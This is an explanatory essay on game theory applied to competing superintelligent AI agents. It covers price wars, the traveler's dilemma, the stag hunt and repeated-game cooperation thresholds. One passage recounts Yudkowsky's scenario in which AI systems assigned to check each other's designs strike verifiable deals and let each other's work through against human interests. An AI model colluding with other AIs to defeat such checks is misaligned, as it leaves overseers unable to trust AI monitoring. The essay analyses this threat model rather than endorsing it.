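# Would superintelligent agents with simple fixed goals keep undercutting each other?

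## What is mutual undercutting, and why ask whether a superintelligence would see it?

Mutual undercutting happens when each of several competing agents acts for its own gain at its rivals' expense, for instance by lowering a price or skimping on quality, and all of them end up worse off than if none had done it. Economists know it from price wars and political scientists from arms races. Writers on artificial intelligence took it up because several AI systems far more capable than people might one day coexist, each with its own goal, and it would matter a great deal whether they weakened one another or struck a bargain. Some expect very capable systems to see where undercutting leads and stop. Others reply that seeing this wouldn't stop them as long as undercutting was still each system's best option.

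### Two sellers and four outcomes

Suppose two agents, A and B, sell the same service, such as document translation, to the same customers. Each chooses once, without knowing what the other will do, whether to hold its price (cooperate) or cut it (defect). In each cell below, the first number is A's profit and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
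| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both agents hold their prices, they split the market at a good margin and earn 3 each. If only A cuts, it takes nearly all the customers and earns 4, while B earns nothing. If both cut, they split the market at a thin margin and earn 1 each. Whatever its rival does, an agent that cuts its price raises its own profit by 1 and lowers its rival's by 3.

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, an agent's *best reply* is the action that best serves its goal, given what the others do. If B holds its price, A's best reply is to cut, since 4 is more than 3. If B cuts, A's best reply is still to cut, since 1 is more than 0. Cutting is therefore a *dominant strategy* for A, meaning a best reply whatever the others do, and the same is true for B. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no agent can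 gain by changing only its own. The only one here is for both sellers to cut, because a seller that raised its price alone would fall from 1 to 0. Both holding is not an equilibrium, because either seller could cut alone and go from 3 to 4.

Yet both sellers prefer 3 to 1. An outcome is *inefficient* if all the agents prefer another available outcome, so this game's only equilibrium is inefficient. Game theorists call any game with payoffs in this order a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects in separate cells, each of whom does better by informing on the other. A game is *one-shot* if the agents play it once and have no later dealings in which to reward or punish each other.

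"Every agent involved" covers only the players, A and B. Their customers do best when both sellers cut prices, and would pay more if the sellers found a way to keep prices up. So calling the undercutting inefficient in the game theorist's sense does not settle whether anyone outside the game should want it to stop.

### A capable agent with a simple goal

The word "superintelligence" has no agreed definition, as Malo Bourgon acknowledged on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, defined it as an AI system better than any human at every cognitive task, and probably better than all humans combined. The question about undercutting requires much less. Here, a superintelligent agent is one that knows the game it is in (the actions, the payoffs on both sides, and the fact that its rival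 knows them too) and makes no mistakes in reasoning about it. This assumption is useful, even though anybody can read a table with four cells, because it rules out error as an explanation. When firms or governments wear one another down, an observer can always suspect that somebody misjudged the situation. If two agents that cannot misjudge it still undercut each other, something other than misjudgment must be the cause.

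A *simple fixed goal* is one that counts only the agent's own quantity of something, gives no weight to rivals' success and does not change. Profit can be such a goal. The standard example in writing on AI is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary system that wants only to have as many paperclips as possible. A highly intelligent agent could have a goal this simple, because the goal ranks the outcomes and the agent's reasoning works out which actions lead to them. The chess program Stockfish beats every human player, though its aim can be stated in one short sentence.

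Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, calls the general point the orthogonality thesis. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) reprinted and responded to one wording of it, "intelligence can be directed toward any compact goal". He agreed that AIs are not automatically nice but found the rest too full of jargon to judge.

Yudkowsky also argues that training might produce this combination. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect catastrophe from advanced AI, he points out that a system with false beliefs makes wrong predictions, and that training corrects these errors, which pushes systems towards the same picture of the world. Nothing comparable corrects a system's goals, because one that wants paperclips can predict the world as well as one that wants staples. He draws strong conclusions from this about how hard it is to give an AI good goals, and many people dispute them. But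 the question of undercutting depends only on the more modest claim that an agent can have narrow goals and still reason extremely well.

An agent that counts only its own profit prefers 3 to 1, so it would like the price war to end. But it also prefers 4 to 3, so it would like even more for its rival to stop undercutting while it continues.

### Where the dispute comes from

Much of the present discussion stems from the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which is mostly about people. Alexander used the name of a devouring god in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* for the force that makes competitors destroy things they all value. In one of his fourteen cases, a garment manufacturer who would like to pay his workers more cannot, because rivals who pay less would undersell him. In another, countries spend between 5 and 30 per cent of their budgets on armies that mostly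 cancel one another out. In the pattern he found, competitors for one thing get the chance to gain more of it by sacrificing some other value. Those who do so prosper, and the rest fail. In the end everyone's relative position is about what it was, but everyone is worse off in absolute terms. Someone looking at the whole system could identify a better arrangement, but nobody inside it can get there alone.

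His first case is the prisoner's dilemma, which he jokingly describes as played by two "very dumb libertarians". With the payoffs above, cutting is the best reply even for a genius, so the argument doesn't depend on the players being stupid, though the joke may suggest it does.

Some of the other cases work differently. In one, rats fill an island to the limit of its food, and those that spend time on art leave fewer descendants than those that only forage, until no artists remain. Selection produces this result without any rat having to choose it or understand anything. In another, every citizen of an imaginary country gives himself electric shocks for eight hours a day, since the rest will unite to kill anyone who stops. Obeying is a citizen's best reply only while the others obey, so if everybody stopped at once, nobody would have a reason to start again. Universal obedience is therefore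 a Nash equilibrium, but obeying is not a dominant strategy, and the shocks might conceivably end if all the citizens saw this at the same time. The two sellers are in a worse position, because even if both stopped undercutting, each would still gain by starting again.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to Alexander, argues that niceness can win if we assume behaviour is 95 per cent selfish rather than 100. That may be true of people, but agents with simple fixed goals are the 100 per cent case by definition. Even 5 per cent less selfishness would not be enough with these payoffs, if that means each seller values its rival's profit at a twentieth of its own. A cut gains the seller 1 and costs the rival 3, so cutting pays as long as the seller values its rival's profit at less than a third of its own.

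A more recent essay, *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), disputes the idea that harsh competition makes everything alike. Harsh competition in nature has produced enormous diversity instead of one dominant organism, partly because most advantages bring diminishing returns and every organism has limited energy. This is a decent reason to doubt that competing AIs would all turn out alike. It is a weaker argument against the price war, since two very different sellers can still destroy each other's profit margins.

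The researchers El and Zou later borrowed the name Moloch from Alexander for a paper on competing AI agents, according to *"Moloch's bargain"?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. The post adds that the same evolutionary forces apply to AI agents in exactly the same way. This seems right for selection. If owners keep replacing the agents that sell less, the agents that remain will be the ones that undercut, whatever any of them understood. But this reasoning doesn't cover agents that look ahead and pick their own actions, and Yudkowsky had predicted the opposite for agents of that kind.

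In *AGI Ruin* he imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals sharing the world with humanity, and says that the natural equilibrium is for the twenty to cooperate with one another and not with people. He is arguing against safety proposals in which humans have AIs check one another's work. Suppose, he writes, that a system that secretly wants paperclips checks designs from a system that secretly wants staples. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through, and a checker able to verify that commitment would have good reason to let them through. The two systems could reach this deal without having any values in common. Humans would be better off if the deal failed, just as customers were better off while the price war lasted.

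In August 2023 Yudkowsky debated George Hotz, a programmer known for unlocking the iPhone who later founded a driver-assistance company, on YouTube, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moderating. Hotz accepted orthogonality at the outset, and the two spent much of their time on how fast AI would advance. But Hotz also asked why machines should band together against humans, given that humans fight wars against one another. Yudkowsky thought sufficiently smart entities would coordinate to avoid any fight that would not end in extermination. When they returned to the subject near the end, Hotz called cooperation among superintelligences a science-fiction plot. Yudkowsky said such systems would converge on it, since they would have a strong motive to find a way to cooperate and would be smart enough to find one.

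The next day Hotz wrote that he was glad to have reached an empirical disagreement, namely whether superintelligent AIs can "solve" the one-shot prisoner's dilemma and both cooperate. "Yudkowsky thinks yes, I think no." For two complex systems in the real world, working under time limits, he was 99 per cent sure that it is impossible. His reasoning starts from the payoffs: each side wants to talk the other into cooperating and then defect, so both defect, although both would rather have cooperated. (He also doubted that practical AIs could prove things about each other's code, or would hand the code over.)

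Only part of this question is empirical. If two agents choose once and separately, with nothing to connect their choices, then defection dominates as a matter of arithmetic, and no observation of future machines could change that. Observation could settle how often superintelligences would face such a game.

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, coined the term "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" in private correspondence. It names the optimistic expectation that AGI systems, once advanced enough, will be extremely good at cooperating with one another. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system with human-level ability or better across most kinds of mental work. Dafoe also co-authored the paper summarized in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The summary describes problems of cooperation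 as those in which agents could improve their joint welfare "but are not easily able to do so".

Each of the two sellers is able to hold its price but has no reason to. The hypothesis applies to them only if being good at cooperating includes being good at creating such a reason, for example by making a promise that the other seller can check.

### Three claims that run together

Arguments on this subject slide easily between three claims about what the agents would do.

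Sellers may keep undercutting each other because each looks only at its own next gain and doesn't realize that its rival will reason the same way. If so, better reasoning would fix the problem, and showing the sellers the payoffs would be enough. Superintelligent agents, in the sense used here, do not make this mistake, and neither Hotz nor Yudkowsky supposes that they would.

Hotz holds instead that the agents notice that everyone loses but have no reason to stop. A would gladly swap 1 for 3, but it cannot choose that swap. It picks only the row while B picks the column, and in either column the lower row gives A more. Alexander describes people caught inside a system in much the same way. Hotz already grants that the agents see that everyone loses, so the common retort that a superintelligence would surely be smart enough to see this does not count against his position.

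Yudkowsky claims that the agents notice and find a way out, which takes more than noticing. They might expect to meet again, so that a cut today would lower their payoffs later. They might sign a contract with a penalty or inspect each other's code. Or they might reason so much alike that neither can expect to cut while the other holds. This last route is the most contested, because the payoffs stay the same and the dispute is over how an agent should reason from them. Hotz and Yudkowsky can both agree that 4 is more than 3. They disagree about whether very capable agents would find themselves, or could put themselves, in a position where they are effectively choosing between 3 and 1.

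## Why can agents that see the bad outcome still end up in it?

The argument for cutting the price in the two sellers' one-shot game is short enough to write out in full.

1. B will either hold its price or cut it, and nothing A does changes which.
2. If B holds, A earns 4 by cutting and 3 by holding.
3. If B cuts, A earns 1 by cutting and 0 by holding.
4. Either way, A earns 1 more by cutting.
5. A wants only its own profit, so A cuts.
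6. B is in the same position, so B cuts too, and each earns 1 when each could have earned 3.

If both sellers read line 6 before they choose, they learn that the argument ends in an outcome they both dislike. Lines 1 to 5 still hold, because none of them depends on A being unaware of that outcome.

Each seller decides only its own price, so no seller alone can choose among the four cells of the table. People who say that the sellers would notice the bad outcome and stop are imagining that the sellers make that choice together. In *On Rationality in the Traveler's Dilemma*, Moro, Auday and Tohmé (2018) think that even completely selfish players should try to avoid outcomes that are worse for everyone, but they accept as reasonable the objection that players "do not choose between outcomes but between strategies".

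Even if B has noticed too, and A knows it, A's best reply is still to cut, whatever it expects B to do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker as saying that there is "no special concept of rationality" for decisions that involve another reasoner. If he is right, A should treat B's choice as one more uncertain fact, like the weather, and do the best it can given its beliefs. In theories of team reasoning, each player asks "what should we do?" rather than "what should I do?", and cooperation follows easily once both do. But an agent that counts only its own profit needs a reason to ask what "we" should do, and in this game acting on the answer lowers its profit by 1.

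Howard Raiffa, an early student of such games, thought economists had probably known well before 1950 that dominant strategies could leave everyone worse off, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Anyone who expects the sellers to stop undercutting each other must show which line of the argument fails. Contracts and repeated dealings change the numbers in lines 2 and 3. Line 1 is in doubt if the sellers can read each other's code or, some philosophers argue, if they reason alike. Line 5 fails if A cares about B's profit.

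### Undercutting by degrees

The sellers don't need to think about each other, because cutting the price is best whatever the rival does. In other games, an agent's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and good reasoning about the other can itself lead to a worse result. The economist Kaushik Basu invented such a game in 1994 and described it for general readers in Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma* (2007). An airline has broken two travellers' identical antiques and doesn't know what they cost. Without conferring, each traveller writes down a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, the airline pays both travellers that amount. If they differ, it pays both the lower number, plus $2 for the traveller who wrote it and minus $2 for the other.

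Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, gave the game to two AI agents that provide a service together. Each picks a quality from 0 to 7 for its own part, and the service is only as good as the weaker part. An agent's payoff is the quality of the whole service, plus a bonus of 4 if it picked the lower number. If they pick the same number, they get 2 each instead. (The payoffs are exactly those of Basu's game with the numbers 2 to 9.)

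| Both choose | Each earns | If one drops a level, it earns | and the other earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | – | – |

When both agents set quality at 7, they earn 9 each. If A drops to 6, the service gets worse, but A takes the whole bonus and earns 10, while B falls to 6. B can anticipate this and drop to 6 as well, which leaves both with 8. Each agent then has the same reason to drop to 5, and so on down to 0. Each step works like the sellers' price cut, with the agent that makes it gaining 1 and the other losing 3. After seven steps both are at 0 and earn 2 each. They stay there because an agent that raised its quality alone would earn nothing.

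No choice here is dominant, since the best reply to 7 is 6 and the best reply to 4 is 3. To reach the lowest quality by reasoning, A has to rule out the other levels one at a time, starting with 7. If there is any chance that B will pick 6 or 7, A does better with 6 than with 7. If B is certain to pick something below 6, A does better by matching B than by picking 7. So no belief about B could make 7 the best reply.

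A only needs to be rational to rule out 7. To rule out 6, A must also know that B is rational and so won't pick 7. To rule out 5, A must know that B knows that A is rational. Each lower number takes one more "knows that" to rule out, and after six of them only 0 is left.

Suppose each agent picks the highest quality it can defend. If both are rational but know nothing about each other, they pick 6 and earn 8. If each also knows that the other is rational, they pick 5 and earn 7. With all six layers in place, they earn 2, even though everything they learned was true and they made no mistakes in reasoning.

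Game theorists usually assume an endless supply of such layers, which they call *common knowledge of rationality*: everybody is rational, everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. This is much stronger than each agent's simply knowing that the other is rational. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, every student comes to class knowing that the instructor will be late, which by itself implies nothing about whether any of them thinks the others know. Basu's travellers need 97 layers to get from 100 down to 2. (A similar argument, run backwards from the last round, unravels cooperation in games that repeat a known number of times.)

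An agent that never makes mistakes could still be unsure whether its rival does, and the undercutting might then stop before it reaches the bottom. However, very capable agents would probably know more about each other's reasoning than people do, and in this game that would lead them to undercut each other further.

Agents could also reach the bad outcome without any foresight. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that typical learning algorithms based only on the learner's own payoff would settle at 0. Ramírez, Smerlak and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma*, modelled a population in which the numbers that earned more spread at the expense of the rest. Without mutation, the higher numbers died out until only the lowest remained, a descent they call the "stairway to hell". When they let strategies mutate at random, high numbers could prevail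 as long as the bonus was small, because players who picked them sometimes met each other. Agents that make no errors would not benefit from this kind of randomness.

### How people play it

C. Monica Capra and three colleagues had economics students at the University of Virginia play the game, and published the results in 1999. Basu describes the design in Scientific American. The students received $6 for taking part, plus whatever they won. They chose a number of cents from 80 to 200, and the experimenters varied the bonus and the matching penalty from 5 to 80 cents. The argument above leads to 80 whatever the size of the bonus, but the students' average choice was 180 with the 5-cent bonus and 120 with the 80-cent one. When they played repeatedly, their choices drifted down towards 80 if the bonus was large and up towards 200 if it was small.

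A little doubt about the other player could produce this pattern even in someone who wants only money. Suppose a student thinks the other will write either 200 or 80. With the 5-cent bonus, writing 199 pays more on average than writing 80 if the chance of 200 is above about 4 per cent. With the 80-cent bonus, a wrong guess costs more, so the chance has to be above 40 per cent.

*Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma* (Becker, Carter and Naeve, 2005) tested players who were less likely than students to have missed the argument. All 51 belonged to the Game Theory Society, and their invitation packet included Basu's original paper. Each submitted one strategy to play against all 50 others, with numbers from 2 to 100, and forecast what the others would do on average. The experimenters paid one player, drawn at random, 20 times that player's average result of $85, or $1,700.

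Of the 51 entrants, 45 chose a single number and the other six chose a mixture. Only three of the 45 chose 2, the equilibrium. Ten chose 100, and 23 chose a number from 95 to 99. Very few entrants expected their opponents to play the equilibrium.

They were right not to expect it. A player who wrote 2 could not have averaged more than $4, so high numbers earned more against these opponents, and anyone who foresaw this and wrote 97 was reasoning well. Becker and colleagues explain the results with a model in which some players always write 100, some always write 2, and the rest look for the best reply without knowing whom they face. Very few players need to always write 100 to change what the rest should do. If there is slightly more than a 2 per cent chance that the opponent will write 100, then 99 is a better choice than 2, even if the opponent is otherwise certain to write 2.

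Moro and colleagues find such explanations unsatisfying because the players knew they faced fellow experts. But one expert can understand the argument and still doubt that another will act on it, and the fact that ten people wrote 100 suggests this doubt was reasonable. The experiment is good evidence that game theorists do not have common knowledge of one another's rationality, but it doesn't show what they would do if they had it.

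The ten themselves are harder to explain, since 99 never earns less than 100 and sometimes earns more. They had little at stake in that last step, because with a 1 in 51 chance of being the player drawn, an extra dollar of average payoff was worth about 39 cents. Perhaps they thought goodwill towards a colleague was worth that much. People also cooperate in simpler games where defecting earns more whatever the other player does. *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Capraro, 2013) discusses an online experiment with payoffs of 20, 15, 5 and 0 cents, the same proportions as the sellers' 4, 3, 1 and 0. The players cooperated 58 per cent of the time in one version and 65 per cent in another, possibly because the experimenters presented the game differently. Some of these players must have cared about something besides their own earnings, or else missed the argument that defecting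 always earns more. A superintelligent agent with a simple fixed goal, by definition, cares only about that goal and would not miss the argument.

Basu expects that even brilliant and ruthless players would choose high numbers, but he admits that it is hard to explain why. Suppose each player expects the other to pick a number from 90 to 99. Then 98 is always at least as good as 99, so both rule out 99. The same reasoning then rules out 98 and eventually the rest of the range. Basu himself would ignore this reasoning, choose about 95, and trust the other player to do something similar. He thinks the problem is the idea that rationality is common knowledge. In Scientific American, he compares this idea to the set of all sets, which mathematicians once found obvious and later had to give up.

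Moro and colleagues try to supply the missing logic. They argue that a player who wants as high a payoff as possible should avoid writing 2, because it always leads to an outcome that is worse for both players than some other. Since the ordinary argument has already eliminated every other number, they conclude that no choice is rational under that goal. They then suggest that the players think only in terms of "high" and "low" numbers, in which case "high" is clearly right. But each player must still write a particular number, and 96 is a better reply to 97 than 97 is. Avoiding 2 because its outcomes are poor doesn't help either, if every other number does worse against what the rival will actually write. The proposal also wouldn't stop the two sellers from undercutting each other, because cutting can lead to 4, the best payoff in their table, so the objection to writing 2 doesn't apply to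 it.

### Where noticing is enough

If the agents in the quality game could pick only 7 or 0, they would still earn 9 each by both picking 7, but an agent that undercut the other would have to go all the way to 0 and would earn 4. Neither would gain by leaving 7 while the other stayed there. Ramírez and colleagues found that in Basu's original game, too, a choice between neighbouring numbers is a prisoner's dilemma, but when the numbers are far apart, the players gain by settling on the high one together.

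Game theorists call a game like this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone goes hungry. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, gives it these payoffs:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

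The only difference from the sellers' table is that a lone defector gets 2 instead of 4. Clifton separates two motives for defecting: greed, the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and fear, the loss avoided by defecting against a defector. The sellers have both motives, each worth 1. The hunters have only fear, because defecting against a cooperator would lower their payoff by 1.

Both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are therefore equilibria. A hunter does better to hunt the stag if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Noticing that everyone is losing helps here, provided each hunter expects the other to notice it too and act accordingly. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms describes a tension between risk and mutual benefit, which raises a question of trust. Common knowledge of rationality does not settle that question, since two rational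 hunters who each expect the other to hunt hares will both do so. But once they have reason to expect the better outcome, neither has any reason to abandon it, whereas the sellers would still have a reason to cut prices even if they trusted each other completely.

Scott Alexander's country of compulsory electric shocks had the same feature. So someone who expects a group of very capable agents to escape a bad situation could well be right about some situations, depending on what an agent would get by defecting while the others cooperate.

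### How goals make the game

That payoff depends partly on the market and partly on what the agents want. Keep the sellers' prices and profits exactly as they were, and change only what each seller counts:

| What each seller counts | Both hold | Holds alone | Cuts alone | Both cut | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own profit | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | always cut |
| Its lead over its rival | 0 | −4 | 4 | 0 | always cut |
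| Its own profit plus half its rival's | 4.5 | 2 | 4 | 1.5 | always hold |

Sellers that care only about their lead have fully opposed goals, since anything that puts one ahead puts the other behind by the same amount. They undercut each other without regret because they are level whether each earns 3 or each earns 1, so a contract to keep prices up would be worthless to them. Sellers that count only their own profit have partly opposed goals. They disagree about who should get the 4, but both prefer 3 to 1. That shared preference makes their undercutting wasteful and gives them something to bargain over. If each gives half weight to the other's profit, holding becomes the dominant strategy and the dilemma disappears.

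However, even agents that care about something other than themselves can face a prisoner's dilemma. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds, each with a final $10,000 to give away. Both value a dollar spent on global warming at 2 units, but Fund 1 values a dollar spent on cleaning the streets of Town 1 at 3 units, and Fund 2 places the same value on a dollar spent cleaning Town 2. If both give to the climate, the result is worth 40,000 units to each. If only one switches to its own town, the result is worth 50,000 to that fund and 20,000 to the other. If both switch, the result is worth 30,000 to each.

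Agents can end up in the bad outcome even when their goals are nearly the same. In their other game, Conitzer and Oesterheld treat the overall quality of the service as what humanity wants. The agents' payoffs never differ from that quality by more than 4, and adding more levels can make the match as close to perfect as one likes. Yet the only equilibrium is the lowest quality available, so the people who use the service lose along with the agents, whereas the sellers' customers gained from the price war. Conitzer and Oesterheld conclude that giving each AI system almost exactly the right goal could still lead to a terrible result from the systems together.

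The dilemma depends on the agents' goals conflicting, not on the goals being simple. Each fund values two different things, and the funds would do no better if each valued twenty, as long as they still disagreed about where the next dollar should go. Two machines that each want as many paperclips in the world as possible, no matter which of them makes the clips, face no dilemma because they rank every outcome the same way. They would come into conflict if each counted only the clips it made itself and both needed the same wire.

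## When does meeting again make it rational not to undercut?

The argument for cutting the price assumed a single choice, but two machines that need the same wire today will probably need it again tomorrow, and the two sellers will set new prices next month. B can then see that A has cut its price and respond by cutting its own. A still earns 1 more in the round in which it cuts, but it may lose more than that in later rounds.

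### What a cut costs later

Suppose both sellers hold the price until one of them cuts, and then both cut in every later round. Game theorists call this rule *grim trigger*. Under it, A can expect one of two streams of profit.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Each later round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **A cuts in round 1** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

By cutting, A gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round. How these compare depends on A's *discount factor*, δ, a number between 0 and 1 for how much the next round counts relative to this one, including the chance that there is a next round. If A holds, its profits are worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which comes to 3/(1 − δ). If A cuts, they are worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding is at least as good as cutting when

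3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, so δ must be at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3.

If A discounts only because the game might end, a discount factor of 1/3 means that each round has a one-in-three chance of leading to another, or half a further round on average. Losing 2 per round for half a round cancels the gain of 1 from undercutting. Most business relationships last longer than that, so the sellers can escape the dilemma fairly easily once they expect to meet again. Below 1/3, no cleverer threat would help, because with these payoffs the only equilibrium is to cut in every round. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a similar example with a threshold of 1/2. Below it the players always defect, and at exactly 1/2 many other equilibria appear.

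A must also believe that B would carry out the threat. Once A has cut, B expects A to keep cutting, so B's best reply is to cut as well. But both would then prefer to go back to earning 3, and very capable negotiators would presumably suggest this quickly. If A expects B to forgive the cut, the threat won't deter A from cutting.

The sellers can avoid this problem with a milder punishment. After a cut, the offender holds its price for one round while the victim cuts, and then both go back to holding. The offender earns 0 instead of 3 in that round. Cheating therefore gains it 1 and costs it 3δ, so the threshold is again 1/3. Refusing the punishment would also gain the offender 1 but lead to another round of punishment, so the same threshold applies. The victim earns 4 during the punishment, so it has no reason to waive it.

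### A prize worth taking once

Suppose that in one round a lone cutter would earn 40 instead of 4, perhaps because a huge customer is about to sign a contract. A would gain 37 by cutting and would still lose only 2 in each later round. The threshold rises to (40 − 3)/(40 − 1) = 37/39, or about 0.95, so A would have to expect at least 18.5 more rounds on average, instead of half a round, for cooperation to be rational. Two sellers that had cooperated for years could stop at that moment, even though neither had changed its goal or made a mistake.

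Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner studied a milder case in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984). Firms in their model are often more tempted to undercut when demand is high, because there is more business to take. They respond by lowering their common price in good times, which makes cheating less attractive. Agents that expect a large prize might likewise make undercutting less tempting by dividing the prize beforehand or agreeing to leave part of it alone.

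The threat of retaliation also deters A only if B will still be able to retaliate. If undercutting drives B out of business for good, A never faces a price war, and no discount factor is high enough to deter A. So a table in which a cheater can take at most one round's customers may be a poor guide to agents that could disable one another.

### More sellers and new ones

Now suppose n sellers offer an identical good to customers who all buy from the cheapest. At the high price, the sellers earn a total profit of π per round, and each gets π/n. A seller that cuts its price slightly takes nearly all of π for one round, but then a price war reduces everyone's profit to zero. Keeping the high price is at least as good as undercutting when (π/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ π, so δ must be at least 1 − 1/n.

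| Sellers | Lowest discount factor | Further rounds each must expect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 |

A seller that undercuts gains the shares of its n − 1 rivals once and then loses its own share in every later round, so not undercutting is rational only if the seller expects at least n − 1 more rounds. With two sellers, the threshold is higher than the 1/3 in the standard table because here undercutting doubles the seller's profit and the price war that follows eliminates all profit.

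Economists call it *tacit collusion* when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement. This attracts new sellers, who can make the high price unsustainable. Suppose five sellers, each with a discount factor of 0.8, share a market at the high price. They are just patient enough not to undercut each other. If a sixth joins them, the discount factor needed to sustain the high price rises to 0.83, and each of the six does better by cutting its price.

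The five could threaten a price war against anyone who enters, but if there were room for one more, they would prefer sharing to fighting, and a newcomer that worked this out would enter. Entry would stop only when a share of the market no longer covered the cost of setting up, or when the next arrival would end the high price for everyone. Copying software costs little, so markets served by AI agents might fill up quickly.

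### Patience and simple goals

A simple fixed goal can make agents unusually reliable in a long game, even though it seemed to make them ruthless in a single game. Human managers discount the future for several reasons, including impatience and the likelihood that they will have changed jobs. An agent whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has no reason to prefer a clip made this year to one made next year. It discounts only for the chance that the game ends. If that chance is 1 per cent per round, its discount factor is 0.99, which is high enough for it to resist the prize of 40 or to share a market with 99 others.

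Sellers can also sustain a high price more easily when they set prices more often. Suppose there is an even chance each year that the market disappears. Sellers that set prices once a year have a discount factor of 0.5, which is just high enough for two sellers of an identical good to sustain the high price. If sellers set prices daily, the discount factor from one day to the next is about 0.998, and more than 500 of them could sustain it.

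An agent that doesn't care about dates may still want its gains early, because it can reinvest them. If capital grows by 5 per cent per round, a profit now is worth 1.05 times the same profit a round later. With the 1 per cent chance of ending, the effective discount factor falls to 0.99/1.05, or about 0.943, slightly below the 37/39 (about 0.949) needed to resist the prize. An agent whose owner may replace it next month also has less reason to wait for later gains, unless the replacement inherits its goal and reputation.

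### What the folk theorem leaves open

The general result behind these thresholds is the *folk theorem*. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) gives one version, which covers any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the one-shot game. If the game repeats endlessly and the players are patient enough, they can sustain that outcome by threatening to return to the one-shot equilibrium for ever, as in grim trigger.

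Fudenberg and Maskin showed that players can often sustain more than this by threatening something worse than ordinary competition, such as selling at a loss. Such punishment also hurts the punisher, who therefore needs a reason to carry it out. A threat to punish those who fail to punish may need another threat behind it, and discounting limits how severe the later threats can be. For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin solve the problem by having both inflict the worst they can on each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to normal. If either deviates, the count starts again. With three or more players, the theorem needs an extra condition to ensure that the group can reward those who carry out a punishment.

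In the standard table, a seller that always cuts earns at least 1 whatever its rival does. Patient sellers can therefore sustain any pair of average profits that some mixture of the four cells would produce, as long as each seller averages more than 1. They can both hold every round and earn 3 each, or take turns cutting and earn 2 each. They can even have B hold every round while A cuts every second round. A then averages 3.5 and B only 1.5, but B accepts this because a price war would leave it with 1.

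Cutting in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the sellers are. If B will cut no matter what A does, A gains nothing by holding. *Supergames*, a textbook chapter on repeated games, notes that the folk theorem does not show which of the many equilibria the players will reach, and very capable agents could disagree about that. Repetition gives A a reason to hold only if A expects B to reward holding and punish cutting.

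### A known last round

The calculation so far assumed that another round was always possible. Suppose instead that the sellers will set prices exactly ten times and that both know it. In round 10 there is no later round to consider, so both cut, as they would in a one-shot game. In round 9 they know that both will cut in round 10 whatever happens now, so neither gains by holding, and both cut. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this *backward induction*. The sellers cut in all ten rounds and earn 10 each instead of the 30 they could have earned.

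The argument holds whether the game lasts ten rounds or ten million. The sellers don't need to know the exact length, as long as it is common knowledge that the game will be over by some fixed date. The argument does depend on the one-shot game having a single equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that results like the folk theorem can hold in finite games when the one-shot game has several. For example, two stag hunters can agree to hunt hares in the last round if anyone misbehaved earlier, so each has something to lose by misbehaving before then.

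Small doubts about the number of rounds can also stop the unravelling. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known*, a very small departure from common knowledge of that number is enough to make cooperation possible. For example, each seller may know the number almost exactly but be unsure what the other knows about it.

### Limits and doubts that help

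In experiments, people do not behave as backward induction requires, and economists have looked for explanations that don't assume kindness or stupidity. Abraham Neyman proposed one in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). His players care only about their own payoff and know the game perfectly, but the complexity of their strategies has a limit, which is "possibly very large".

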